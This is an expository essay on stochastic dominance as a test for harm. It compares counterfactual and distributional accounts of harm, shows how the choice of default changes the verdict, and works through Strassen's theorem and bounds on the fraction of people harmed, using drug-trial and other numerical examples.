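# Stochastic dominance as a test for harm

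## Harm, default actions and outcome distributions

One probability distribution stochastically dominates another if, for any level of outcome, it gives at least as great a chance of doing that well or better. Economists use this relation to rank investments and income distributions, and statisticians use it to compare treatments. It can also serve as a test for harm, in which an action counts as harmless if its distribution of outcomes dominates that of some baseline action. This test is appealing because experiments can supply both distributions, whereas no experiment can show what would have happened to a particular person under the action nobody took.

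In a hypothetical example, a disease kills 60 of every 100 untreated patients, and a drug reduces the deaths to 40. Giving the drug is the *chosen action*, the one being tested, and withholding it is the *default action*, the baseline. Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, Y1 with the drug and Y0 without it. An outcome is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, so higher values are better. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended them to non-randomised studies.

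The *outcome distribution* of an action gives the share of patients with each outcome, or the probability of each outcome. With the drug, 60 per cent survive and 40 per cent die; without it, 40 per cent survive and 60 per cent die. These distributions do not show whether the patients who survive with the drug would also have survived without it. That requires a *coupling*, a joint distribution of the outcome with the drug (Y1) and the outcome without it (Y0) that agrees with both outcome distributions and specifies how often each pair of outcomes occurs.

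Philosophers mostly define harm using such pairs. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson (2018) calls this account probably the most widely held. The word "overall" matters because a rescuer who breaks your leg while saving your life has probably benefited you. In the notation above, the drug harms a patient if Y1 is lower than Y0. This is *counterfactual harm*, and the share of patients who suffer it is the *fraction harmed*.

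The account is simple and explains why an early death is bad for the person who dies, but it has awkward cases. In Carlson's example, someone breaks your nose with a fist when a baseball bat would otherwise have injured you even more, and the account classes the punch as a benefit. Adam Wingårdh raises a more general objection in a paper described in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that the victim would not have been. If that is right, a single definite Y0 for each patient is often an idealisation.

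### What a trial leaves open

A randomised trial assigns patients to the drug or to no treatment by chance. This makes the two groups alike on average, so the survival rate among the treated estimates what the whole population's rate would be if everyone took the drug, and the untreated group's rate estimates what it would be under the default of no treatment. The trial therefore yields both outcome distributions. But we observe only one outcome for each patient. If a treated patient dies, we observe Y1 = 0 but not Y0, and enrolling more patients does not change this. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* that randomisation identifies the distribution of each potential outcome but not their coupling within individuals. Sorting patients by age or medical history does not reveal the coupling either. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026)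 point out in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that the average effect within each subgroup still compares one group mean with another.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) uses two groups of patients, both with the survival rates of the drug example, to show how much this leaves open. The table sorts 100 patients from each group by their pair of potential outcomes.

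| | Would survive with the drug | Would die with the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would survive without it** | Group A: 40; Group B: 10 | Group A: 0; Group B: 30 | 40 in both |
| **Would die without it** | Group A: 20; Group B: 50 | Group A: 40; Group B: 10 | 60 in both |
| **Total** | 60 in both | 40 in both | 100 in both |

A trial can estimate only the totals, which are the same in both groups. But the drug harms nobody in group A, while out of every 100 patients in group B, it kills 30 who would have lived without it and saves 50.

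This does not depend on the particular figures. With a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, there are four types of people: those who survive either way, those who die either way, those whom the treatment saves and those whom it kills. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes a family of causal models that mix these types in different proportions and agree on every observation and every intervention, but imply different counterfactuals. The same problem arises when outcomes are on a continuous scale. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) uses an example from the statistician Philip Dawid in which the answer to "what if this person had received the treatment?" depends on a quantity that no randomised trial can reveal.

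An analyst can always get a single figure for the fraction harmed by adding an assumption. If the drug never leaves anyone worse off, group A's table is the only one possible. If Y1 and Y0 are statistically independent, the fraction harmed is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Wu and Wang list other options, such as assuming a correlation between the two potential outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, call such assumptions untestable in principle. Each concerns a pair of outcomes that nobody ever observes together.

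### A test on distributions alone

A regulator who defines harm counterfactually therefore cannot, in general, learn from a trial how many people a drug harms, however large the trial. This is a good part of the case for a definition that needs only the outcome distributions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add a reason from medical practice. In medical ethics, when outcomes are uncertain, a doctor breaches the duty not to harm by departing from a standard of due care. Trials comparing average outcomes often decide which treatments meet that standard. A doctor can therefore prescribe an accepted treatment that does as well on average as the alternative without breaching the duty, even if some patients end up worse off than they would have been. Sarvet and Stensrud accordingly define *interventionist harm* using only quantities that experiments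 can reveal. It occurs when the expected utility of the chosen action, given the patient's relevant features, is lower than that of the default.

An expected value can rise even when some people end up worse off. In *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016) imagine a new training programme for athletes. Performance rises with natural talent under both the old and new programmes, so everyone keeps the same rank. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the old programme, and mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5 under the new one. The average goes up, but a quarter of the athletes do worse. They argue that anyone who asks whether a new treatment is better than the old one should compare the whole distributions, not just the means.

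An action passes the *dominance test* for harm if, at every level of outcome, it makes reaching at least that level as likely as the default does, or more likely. Suppose that some patients who take the drug survive with a lasting disability, and that 30 of every 100 treated patients recover fully, compared with 15 of every 100 untreated patients. The drug passes because it improves both the chance of surviving and the chance of full recovery. If it had saved the same number of lives but cut full recoveries from 15 to 10, it would have failed, because full recovery would have been more likely under the default.

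This test gives the same result for groups A and B because it uses only the totals. It is disputed whether such a test can be a test for harm at all. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) hold in *Counterfactual harm* that harm requires counterfactuals.

### What the distribution describes

So far, the distributions have described shares of a population. The same mathematics applies to one person's chances and to the total value of the world, but what passing the dominance test means depends on which of these the distribution describes.

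Suppose that under the default Ann has a well-being of 10 and Bob has 5, and that the chosen action would certainly leave Ann with 4 and Bob with 12. The action passes the test on total value, which rises from 15 to 16. It fails on the distribution of well-being in the population, because everyone has at least 5 under the default but only Bob does after the action. On individual prospects, it fails for Ann and passes for Bob. Now suppose instead that the action makes Ann and Bob trade places, so that she has 5 and he has 10. The action then passes on both total value and the population distribution, since neither changes, even though Ann loses half her well-being.

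On the population reading, a pass is a guarantee about how many people stand at or above each level, but not about who they are. When the distribution describes one person's chances, a pass is a guarantee to that person about her prospects. Richens and colleagues use a distribution this way in their example of Alice, who has invested $80 and expects a return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The default is to leave the investment alone. Her AI assistant could instead make a trade that adds $10 for certain, which shifts the whole distribution upwards and so passes the dominance test. Or it could multiply the investment by 20. That raises her expected return to $2,000 but turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000, and the action fails the test because it makes large losses more likely.

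If 60 per cent of patients survive, a particular patient's chance of survival is 60 per cent only if nothing known about her sets her apart from the rest. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss a policy that is certain to harm one particular individual and another that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of harm. Both have one expected victim, but that individual faces certain harm under the first policy and only a small risk under the second. Beckers and colleagues note that people feel very differently about the two.

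*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) comes close to the total-value reading. In it, a planner chooses a rule for turning trial data into a treatment policy. Because the data vary by chance, each rule produces a distribution of overall welfare. The planner prefers one rule to another if its welfare distribution is at least as good, by stochastic dominance, in every possible state of the world, and strictly better in some. A rule can pass this test however much some individuals lose, provided that others gain enough to make up for it. The test also requires a decision about how to add up different people's welfare, which trial data alone cannot settle.

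### The choice of default

Every result of the test depends on the choice of default. Suppose the hospital could also offer surgery or an established course of care, with the following results per 100 patients.

| Option | Survive | Recover fully | Verdict on the new drug with this option as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 60 | 30 | |
| No treatment | 40 | 15 | Passes |
| Surgery | 50 | 45 | Fails: better for survival, worse for full recovery |
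| Established care | 70 | 40 | Fails: worse at both levels |

The drug is the same in every row. A manufacturer can truthfully report that the drug passes when compared with no treatment, but a patient who would otherwise have received established care has reason to object.

Counterfactual harm depends just as much on the alternative used for comparison. In a hypothetical tuberculosis example, Sawant and Stensrud compare weak antibiotics with strong ones and with no treatment. At most half of the patients do worse on the weak antibiotics than they would on strong ones, but at least two thirds do worse than they would with no treatment.

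Richens and colleagues make this dependence explicit by including the default in the question. Their "harm query" takes a causal model, a utility function, a default action or policy and, optionally, a restriction to certain causal pathways. They compare this with the effect of a treatment, which is also undefined until someone specifies the alternative. They offer no general method for finding the right default, but they use worked cases to argue that ordinary questions about harm usually imply one.

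Two cases involve a disease that half of untreated patients survive. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80 per cent of treated patients survive. In the first case, a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 does nothing, and the patient dies. The implied default is treatment 1, so the doctor's omission has a positive expected harm. In the second case, a bystander with no duty of care does nothing, and the patient dies. The implied default is doing nothing, so the bystander has failed to benefit the patient but has not harmed him. The dominance test also separates the two omissions, because the untreated patient's 50 per cent chance of survival fails against the doctor's default of 80 per cent but passes against the bystander's default of 50 per cent.

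Guidelines do not always supply the default, however. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent. Suppose a doctor gives it, as the guidelines recommend, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the guideline treatment were the default, the harm would be zero by definition, because the treatment would be compared with itself. Richens and colleagues think that someone who asks whether the treatment harmed this patient wants a comparison with no treatment. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients and treatment 1 harms none. Beckers and colleagues get 20 per cent for treatment 2 and 16 per cent for treatment 1, partly because they compare all three options at once.

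The dominance test shares the feature that makes the guideline default convenient for the doctor. Any distribution weakly dominates itself, so an institution that can choose its current practice as the default will always pass the test by continuing that practice. Richens and colleagues answer a similar worry about their definition by saying that the default is only a baseline for comparison and doesn't imply moral approval. That is a fair defense of the definition, but it leaves the choice of baseline to whoever applies it.

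In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm by comparing outcomes with a default level of utility. They expect people to disagree about the default and consider it an advantage that their definition makes the disagreement explicit. They describe a hospital that uses an automated system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this death with the probable outcome of a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy. Both sides may accept that a human would probably have caught the tumour and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed.

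## First-order dominance and what it guarantees

Once people have settled on a default, the dominance test compares two curves. The cumulative distribution function F1 gives, for each outcome y, the probability that the chosen action leads to y or something worse. F0 gives the same probability for the default. The chosen action has *first-order dominance* over the default if F1(y) ≤ F0(y) at every y. The lower curve is the better one, since it puts less probability on ending up at or below each level. For the new drug compared with no treatment, the curves take these values:

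| Outcome y | F1(y), new drug | F0(y), no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Survival with a disability | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Full recovery | 1 | 1 |

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) uses a stricter version, common in decision theory, that also requires a greater chance of reaching at least one level. The weak version given here works better as a test for harm, because an action that changes nothing should count as harmless.

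Even the weak version is hard to satisfy. Scauda and colleagues note that one normal distribution can dominate another only if both have the same standard deviation. If the standard deviations differ, their cumulative distribution curves cross, however far apart the means are. The training programme for athletes in the previous section fails the test because its wider spread makes very low scores more likely.

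### Quantiles and utilities

First-order dominance holds exactly when every quantile is at least as high under the chosen action as under the default. The quantile Q(u) is the lowest outcome at which the curve F reaches u, so Q(0.5) is the median. For example, the median outcome is death if patients don't get the drug and survival with a disability if they do.

The proof uses the fact that F(y) ≥ u exactly when Q(u) ≤ y (Colonius, 2015, *An invitation to coupling and copulas*). Suppose F1 dominates F0, and let y be the quantile Q1(u). Then F1(y) ≥ u. Dominance implies F0(y) ≥ F1(y), so F0(y) ≥ u and therefore Q0(u) ≤ y = Q1(u).

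For the converse, suppose that every quantile is at least as high under the chosen action. Take any outcome y, and any u between 0 and 1 that is no larger than F1(y). Then Q0(u) ≤ Q1(u) ≤ y, so F0(y) ≥ u. This holds for every such u, so F0(y) ≥ F1(y).

Equivalently, every non-decreasing utility function has at least as high an expectation under the chosen action. Suppose death has a utility of 0, survival with a disability has a utility of d, and full recovery has a utility of r, where r ≥ d ≥ 0. Everyone who survives contributes d, and everyone who recovers fully contributes a further r − d. Expected utility is 0.6d + 0.3(r − d) with the drug and 0.4d + 0.15(r − d) without it, so the drug does at least as well for any such d and r.

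The same sum works for any finite list of outcomes y1 < y2 < … < yn. If v is the utility function, then

E[v(Y)] = v(y1) + Σ [v(yk) − v(yk−1)] × P(Y ≥ yk),

where the sum runs from k = 2 to n. No step in utility is negative, and dominance makes each probability P(Y ≥ yk) at least as large under the chosen action, so the total cannot be smaller.

The proof of the converse uses evaluators who each care only about whether the outcome exceeds some level y. Such an evaluator assigns a utility of 1 to outcomes above y and 0 to the rest, so her expected utility is 1 − F(y). If these evaluators weakly prefer the chosen action for every y, then F1(y) ≤ F0(y) at every y.

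When the test fails, at least one evaluator who prefers more to less will favour the default, and her preferences need not be unusual. For example, the drug gives better survival than surgery, the default, but fewer full recoveries. An evaluator will prefer the drug if she values survival with a disability at more than 60 per cent of full recovery, and surgery if she values it at less.

### Strassen's theorem

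The equivalences so far concern whole distributions, but a theorem associated with the mathematician Volker Strassen connects dominance to individual outcomes: F1 dominates F0 if and only if some coupling has Y1 ≥ Y0 with certainty. The chosen action passes exactly when outcomes under the two actions can be matched so that it leaves nobody worse off.

Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, studied the general problem of when a joint distribution with prescribed marginals exists. Lindvall (1999), in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination*, gave a reasonably complete and straightforward proof of the dominance result.

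For the easy direction, suppose that some coupling has Y1 ≥ Y0 with certainty. Then Y0 ≤ y whenever Y1 ≤ y, so the probability that Y1 ≤ y cannot exceed the probability that Y0 ≤ y, which means F1(y) ≤ F0(y).

For the other direction, we have to build a harmless coupling. When outcomes lie on a single scale, we can use the *rank-preserving coupling*. We draw a number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and treat it as a person's rank. We then give that person the outcome Q1(U) under the chosen action and Q0(U) under the default. Q1(U) has distribution F1, because Q1(U) ≤ y exactly when U ≤ F1(y), which happens with probability F1(y). By the same reasoning, Q0(U) has distribution F0, so this is a coupling. If F1 dominates F0, every quantile is at least as high under the chosen action, so Q1(U) ≥ Q0(U) for every U and the coupling harms nobody. It also completes the argument about utility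 when outcomes are continuous, since v(Q1(U)) is never below v(Q0(U)) and so cannot have a lower expectation.

For 100 patients and the new drug, the rank-preserving coupling looks like this:

| Rank, from the worst outcome | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | Death | Death |
| 41 to 60 | Death | Survival with a disability |
| 61 to 70 | Survival with a disability | Survival with a disability |
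| 71 to 85 | Survival with a disability | Full recovery |
| 86 to 100 | Full recovery | Full recovery |

Under this coupling, 35 patients gain and nobody loses.

The theorem also holds when outcomes are only partly ordered, as when doctors score patients on both pain and mobility and refuse to trade one against the other. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) gives this general form. The chosen action must make every "increasing" set of outcomes at least as likely as the alternative does. A set is increasing if, for each outcome in it, it also contains every better outcome. The coupling can no longer be built by matching ranks, and Soo (2015), in *A Monotone Isomorphism Theorem*, notes that the general proof is non-trivial even for a finite set of outcomes.

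Soo's version of the theorem is especially easy to apply when outcomes lie on a single scale, because only the rank-preserving coupling needs checking. That coupling harms no one if and only if dominance holds. If it harms someone, so does every other coupling.

A failed test therefore shows that some people are worse off under the chosen action than they would be under the default. If F1(y) is greater than F0(y) at some y, the share of people who would be above y under the default but are at or below y under the chosen action is at least F1(y) − F0(y). For example, if surgery is the default and 45 of every 100 patients recover fully after it, against 30 with the drug, then at least 15 of every 100 would do worse on the drug than after surgery, whatever the coupling.

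This bound is also the best possible. *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem for Eventual Domination* (Jaffe and Raban, 2025) proves an equality which implies that, on a single scale, the smallest fraction harmed that the two distributions allow equals the largest gap F1(y) − F0(y). For the athletes, this gap is about 4 per cent, so the two distributions alone establish only that at least that fraction do worse. The 25 per cent in the previous section depends on the further assumption that every athlete keeps the same rank.

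### Two possible outcomes

If patients can only live or die, the dominance test reduces to a comparison of survival rates. Let p1 be the probability of survival under the chosen action and p0 the probability under the default. The curves can differ only in the probability of death, which is 1 − p1 for the chosen action and 1 − p0 for the default, so F1 dominates F0 exactly when p1 ≥ p0. Since the average effect of the action is p1 − p0, the action passes the test exactly when its average effect is not negative. The test then gives the same result as interventionist harm, provided that utility is higher for survival than for death.

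With more than two outcomes, dominance still implies a non-negative average effect, but the implication no longer runs the other way.

The two-outcome case also has only one harmless coupling, which for the drug is group A from the previous section. Scauda and colleagues describe each coupling in this case by its odds ratio, which measures how strongly survival under one action goes with survival under the other. The ratio is 1 when the two are independent. It is infinite in group A, which is the strongest possible positive dependence, and about 0.07 in group B.

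### A harmless coupling and the true one

With more outcomes, there can be many harmless couplings. Côté and Wang (2026), in *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments*, give a small example with outcomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 without treatment and 2, 3, 4 and 5 with it. The treated distribution dominates. Here are two couplings that harm nobody:

| Outcome without treatment | With treatment, if everyone gains 1 | With treatment, if one person gains 4 |
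|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |

The average gain is 1 in both columns, and the data fit both equally well. Côté and Wang point out that the difference could still matter to a doctor. Suppose the numbers are an antidepressant's side effects on blood pressure, so higher is now worse. A doctor might accept a rise of 1 for everyone but hesitate to prescribe a drug that could raise one patient's reading by 4.

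These couplings lie at opposite extremes. The one in which everyone gains 1 is the rank-preserving coupling, and Côté and Wang prove that no harmless coupling has a larger share of people who gain. The other coupling leaves as many people as possible unaffected. Colonius shows that the share of people with the same outcome under both actions cannot exceed the sum of each outcome's smaller probability under the two actions. Here the limit is three quarters, with one quarter each from outcomes 2, 3 and 4. Lindvall shows that requiring nobody to lose does not lower this limit. So even if we knew the treatment was harmless, it could help anywhere from a quarter of people to all of them.

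But the data do not show that the treatment is harmless. If these are the outcomes of four people, there are 24 ways to pair each untreated outcome with a treated one, and all 24 fit both distributions exactly. In eight of them the treatment harms nobody, and in the other 16 it leaves at least one person worse off. Strassen's theorem guarantees that a harmless pairing exists, but it gives no reason to think that the true pairing is one of these.

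Analysts who want to say more about individuals need a further assumption, and a popular one is *rank preservation*. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) uses it to fill in a person's missing outcome. The method finds the person's rank among people who had the same treatment, then takes the outcome at that rank in the distribution for the other treatment. In Côté and Wang's example, a treated person with an outcome of 3 ranks second from the bottom, so the method infers an outcome of 2 without treatment. If in fact one person gained 4 and the treatment affected no one else, this is wrong, because the person with 3 would have had 3 either way.

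Quantile comparisons need no such assumption, as long as we read them as comparisons between positions in two rankings. *Heterogeneous Earnings Effects of the Job Corps by Gender Earnings* (2019), which studies an American training programme, notes that the data can identify differences between earnings quantiles without rank preservation, but that identifying the effect on each person takes a strong assumption of this kind. Treating quantile differences as individual effects can also make those effects look more uniform than they are. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) cites a standard result that the average squared difference between quantiles is never larger than the average squared individual effect. In the four-person example, the average square is 1 for the quantile differences and 4 for the individual effects if one person receives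 the whole gain.

An analyst can also assume directly that the treatment harms nobody. Economists call this *monotone treatment response*, and Côté and Wang list studies that use it, including work on private tutoring and food assistance. By Strassen's theorem, the assumption can hold only if the treated distribution dominates, so a trial can refute it by showing that dominance fails, but finding dominance does not confirm it.

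If we assume that treatment harms nobody, an extra trial arm can narrow the possibilities for who gains how much. In another of Côté and Wang's examples, outcomes are 0 and 2 without treatment and 2 and 4 with the full treatment. If nobody loses, either both people gain 2 or one gains 4 and the other nothing. Suppose that a partial treatment gives outcomes of 1 and 3, and that neither the partial treatment nor the step up to the full one makes anybody worse off. The person who starts at 2 must then move to 3 and on to 4, and the person who starts at 0 must move to 1 and on to 2, so both gain 2. This conclusion still depends on the assumption that neither step harms anybody.

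Other assumptions, such as independence, rule out the harmless coupling. Scauda and colleagues note that dominance guarantees such a coupling only when every coupling is allowed. In the previous section, assuming independence gave a figure of 16 per cent harmed for a drug that passes the test.

### What a pass guarantees

If an action passes the test, everyone who prefers more to less can still accept it, whatever their attitude to risk, as long as they care only about the probabilities of the outcomes. A regulator can therefore conclude that the drug is at least as good as no treatment without finding out how patients weigh disability against death.

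This agreement extends beyond people who maximise expected utility. Tarsney observes that the best-known alternatives, including theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, also respect stochastic dominance, and reports knowing of no widely discussed normative theory that violates it. The original version of prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, allowed violations, and largely for that reason it gave way to a later version that rules them out. Tarsney also defends the principle informally, arguing that whatever level of value someone cites in favour of the dominated option, the dominating option is at least as likely to reach it.

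An action that passes the test also does not raise the probability of falling below any threshold, such as a poverty line, a blood count or the income needed to keep a house. Nobody has to choose the threshold in advance. A higher average does not guarantee this, because an action that raises average income can still push more people below the poverty line.

Finally, the chosen action cannot produce an outcome below the worst that the default allows. If the default never gives less than some level m, then F0 is zero everywhere below m, and F1 must be zero there too. How much protection this gives depends on the default. If every patient is sure to survive under the default, no patient can die under the chosen action. If the default sometimes kills, the chosen action may kill as well, though no more often, and those who die may include people who would have done well under the default.

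Because the test requires unanimity among evaluators, it rejects actions many people would consider obvious improvements. Tarsney compares a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 51 per cent chance of saving 10. If the 51 per cent chance is the default, switching to the chance of saving 1,000 fails the test, because it raises the probability of saving nobody from 49 to 50 per cent. An evaluator who cared only about avoiding the result of saving nobody would object. Second-order dominance relaxes the requirement by needing only risk-averse evaluators to agree.

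### Statewise dominance

Stochastic dominance is easy to confuse with *statewise dominance*. One option statewise dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

Tarsney uses a coin toss to separate first-order dominance from statewise dominance. A Heads ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. A Tails ticket pays $2 if the coin lands tails and nothing otherwise. Suppose your default is to keep a Heads ticket, but you swap it for a Tails ticket. The chance of getting at least $1 is one half either way, and the chance of getting $2 rises from zero to one half, so the swap passes the first-order dominance test. But there is no statewise dominance here, since on heads the swap leaves you with nothing instead of $1.

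Here the same coin determines both payoffs, so we know the true coupling, and it is not harmless. The harmless coupling describes a different ticket, one that pays $2 on heads. That ticket has the same outcome distribution as the Tails ticket but, unlike the Tails ticket, it statewise dominates the Heads ticket.

Some philosophers use this kind of rearrangement to argue for stochastic dominance as a principle of rational choice. As Tarsney sets out the argument, we first divide the possibilities into sufficiently many equally likely states. If one option stochastically dominates another, we can then rearrange its payoffs among the states until it statewise dominates the other. A rational person should reject statewise dominated options. If only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, and not which state brings which payoff, the rearrangement makes no difference, so she should reject stochastically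 dominated options too.

For someone holding a ticket, the premise about reshuffling is easy to accept. Two dollars on heads is worth as much as two dollars on tails, and if it weren't, the values of the payoffs should already reflect that. The premise is much harder to accept when the distribution describes a population, because the equally likely states are then people, and reshuffling the payoffs takes good outcomes from some and gives them to others.

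## How many people can lose when dominance holds

Reshuffling outcomes among people can hurt almost all of them without changing the distribution. Suppose 100 people would each get a different outcome from 1 to 100 under the default. The chosen action moves everyone down one place except the person at the bottom, who goes to the top. Ninety-nine people lose, but the two outcome distributions are identical, so the action passes the dominance test.

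Improving the whole distribution by one step hardly helps. Let the outcomes of n people be 1, 2, …, n under the default and 2, 3, …, n + 1 under the chosen action. This is the four-person example from the previous section, extended to any number of people. One possible coupling is:

| Person | Outcome under the default | Outcome under the chosen action | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | n | Gains n − 1 |
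| Second | 2 | n + 1 | Gains n − 1 |
| Each of the others | k, from 3 to n | k − 1 | Loses 1 |

Everyone except the first two people loses, which is n − 2 people (2 of 4, or 98 of 100). With 100 people, the two winners gain 99 each and the other 98 lose 1 each, so the average gain is 1. This is the most people who can lose under any coupling, because the chosen action never produces an outcome below 2, so the people who would have 1 or 2 under the default cannot lose.

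Many people can lose even when the improvement is much larger. If the outcomes 1 to 100 become 51 to 150, the average gain is 50, but as many as 49 of the 100 people can be worse off.

### The smallest and largest fraction harmed

The same reasoning works for any two distributions. The fraction harmed must lie between these bounds:

- **Lower bound:** the larger of zero and the greatest value of F1(y) − F0(y).
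- **Upper bound:** one minus the greatest value of F0(y) − P(Y1 < y).

The previous section gave the lower bound. To find the upper bound, we can start with any level y. Anyone who would be at or below y under the default and is at or above y under the chosen action has not lost. A share F0(y) of people meet the first condition, and all but a share P(Y1 < y) meet the second. At least F0(y) − P(Y1 < y) therefore meet both, so at most 1 − F0(y) + P(Y1 < y) can lose. This holds at every level, so we can choose the one that gives the tightest limit. In the shift example, we can use y = 2, which gives a limit of 1 − 2/n because F0(2) is 2/n and P(Y1 < 2) is zero.

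Here are the bounds for the examples so far:

| Default | Chosen action | Dominance test | Fewest harmed, per 100 | Most harmed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | New drug | Passes | 0 | 40 |
| Surgery | New drug | Fails | 15 | 50 |
| Established care | New drug | Fails | 10 | 70 |
| Old training programme | New training programme | Fails | 4 | 83 |
| Outcomes 1 to 100 | Outcomes 2 to 101 | Passes | 0 | 98 |

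The lower bound on the number of people harmed is zero exactly when the action passes the test. Strassen's theorem implies that an action that fails must harm someone, but passing shows only that it might harm nobody. An action that passes can harm more people than one that fails. For example, the drug might pass when the default is no treatment but harm 40 of every 100 patients, and fail when the default is surgery but harm only 15.

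The distributions alone can prove an action harmless only if the upper bound is also zero. This requires the worst outcome of the chosen action to be at least as good as the best outcome of the default. Few real treatments come close to this.

Suppose the only outcomes are survival and death, and the probability of survival is p0 under the default and p1 under the chosen action. The fraction harmed is then at least p0 − p1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1. The upper bound holds because the people killed by the drug must be among those who would have lived without it and among those who die with it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where half of users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The new design may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have stopped every user who would have clicked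 from clicking and led all the others to click.

### Where the bounds come from

Andrei Kolmogorov asked how much the distribution of a sum of two random variables can vary if we know the distribution of each but not how they are related. The change in a person's outcome, Y1 − Y0, is the sum of Y1 and −Y0. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, credit the first solutions to G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf, who published independently in 1982. Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park brought the bounds into causal inference in 2010.

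The upper bound contains P(Y1 < y) rather than F1(y) because a person with the same outcome under both actions has not lost. The simpler formula with F1(y), which Yan and colleagues use, is just as tight when outcomes are continuous. But it gives 99 rather than 98 in the example with 100 people. When patients can only live or die, its upper bound on the share harmed by the drug is 80 per cent, even though only 40 per cent would have survived without it. Zhang and Richardson trace errors of this kind to a 1990 paper by Robert Williamson and Tom Downs, and show that later work on treatment effects repeated them.

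They also distinguish a bound that some coupling reaches from one that couplings can only approach. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under both actions. The upper bound on the fraction harmed is then 100 per cent. Couplings can come arbitrarily close to this bound, but none can reach it, because the average would fall if everyone lost, and it is the same under both actions. If the outcomes under at least one of the actions are discrete, some coupling always reaches the bound.

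The bounds depend only on the order of the outcomes, so they also apply where averages make little sense. *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (Lu, Ding and Dasgupta, 2018) gives the example of averaging "high school" and "PhD", and derives the bounds for ordered categories by constructing couplings that reach them. In one of the paper's examples, the shares in the worst, middle and best categories are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 without treatment and 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 with it. The treated distribution dominates, but up to two fifths of people can do worse with treatment.

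### How much the losers lose

The fraction harmed counts a person who loses a little the same as one who loses a lot. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, looks instead at the average change among the people whom an action affects worst, such as the worst-affected tenth. One example uses normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 under both actions and a higher mean under the chosen action, which therefore dominates. If the means differ by 0.5 and the two potential outcomes are jointly normal, the result depends on their correlation:

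| Correlation between Y1 and Y0 | Fraction harmed | Average change among the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 31% | −1.3 |
| 0 | 36% | −2.0 |
| −1 | 40% | −3.0 |

A trial would give the same data for every row. Couplings that are not jointly normal can bring the fraction harmed close to 80 per cent.

Some economists accept this ignorance because they think a policymaker should choose between distributions. Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, whom Kallus quotes, recommend comparing the quantiles of the two distributions for this reason. Kallus objects that this treats the policymaker as someone choosing between two lotteries, each of which draws a person's outcome at random. Anyone concerned with equity should worry about the people who receive the outcomes. Some of them may lose even if every policymaker who prefers more to less would choose the action.

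### Narrowing the range with covariates

Trials usually record *covariates*, which are features such as age or medical history that patients have before treatment. These cannot reveal the coupling, but they can rule out some possibilities. Suppose that half of the patients in the drug example carry a certain blood marker, and that we count only survival:

| Patients | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
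|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with the marker | 30 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 50 without the marker | 10 | 35 | 0 | 10 |
| All 100, using the marker | 40 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| All 100, ignoring the marker | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The drug passes the dominance test for the whole population but fails it for patients with the marker. It must harm at least 5 of those patients, and it can harm at most 35 of the 100 patients overall.

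In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus proves that this method gives the tightest possible bounds when there are two possible outcomes. Let p0(x) and p1(x) be the survival rates among patients with features x. The lower bound is the average over all patients of p0(x) − p1(x), with negative values counted as zero. The upper bound is the average of the smaller of p0(x) and 1 − p1(x). The lower bound is positive exactly when the average effect is negative for some group of patients defined by the covariates.

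The two bounds meet only if, for almost every set of features, all patients with those features would have the same outcome under at least one of the actions. For instance, if all patients with certain features would die without the drug, it cannot harm any of them. In a simulation, Kallus varied how well seven features predicted the outcomes. When they predicted nothing, the fraction harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. As they became more predictive, the range shrank towards a single value of 25 per cent.

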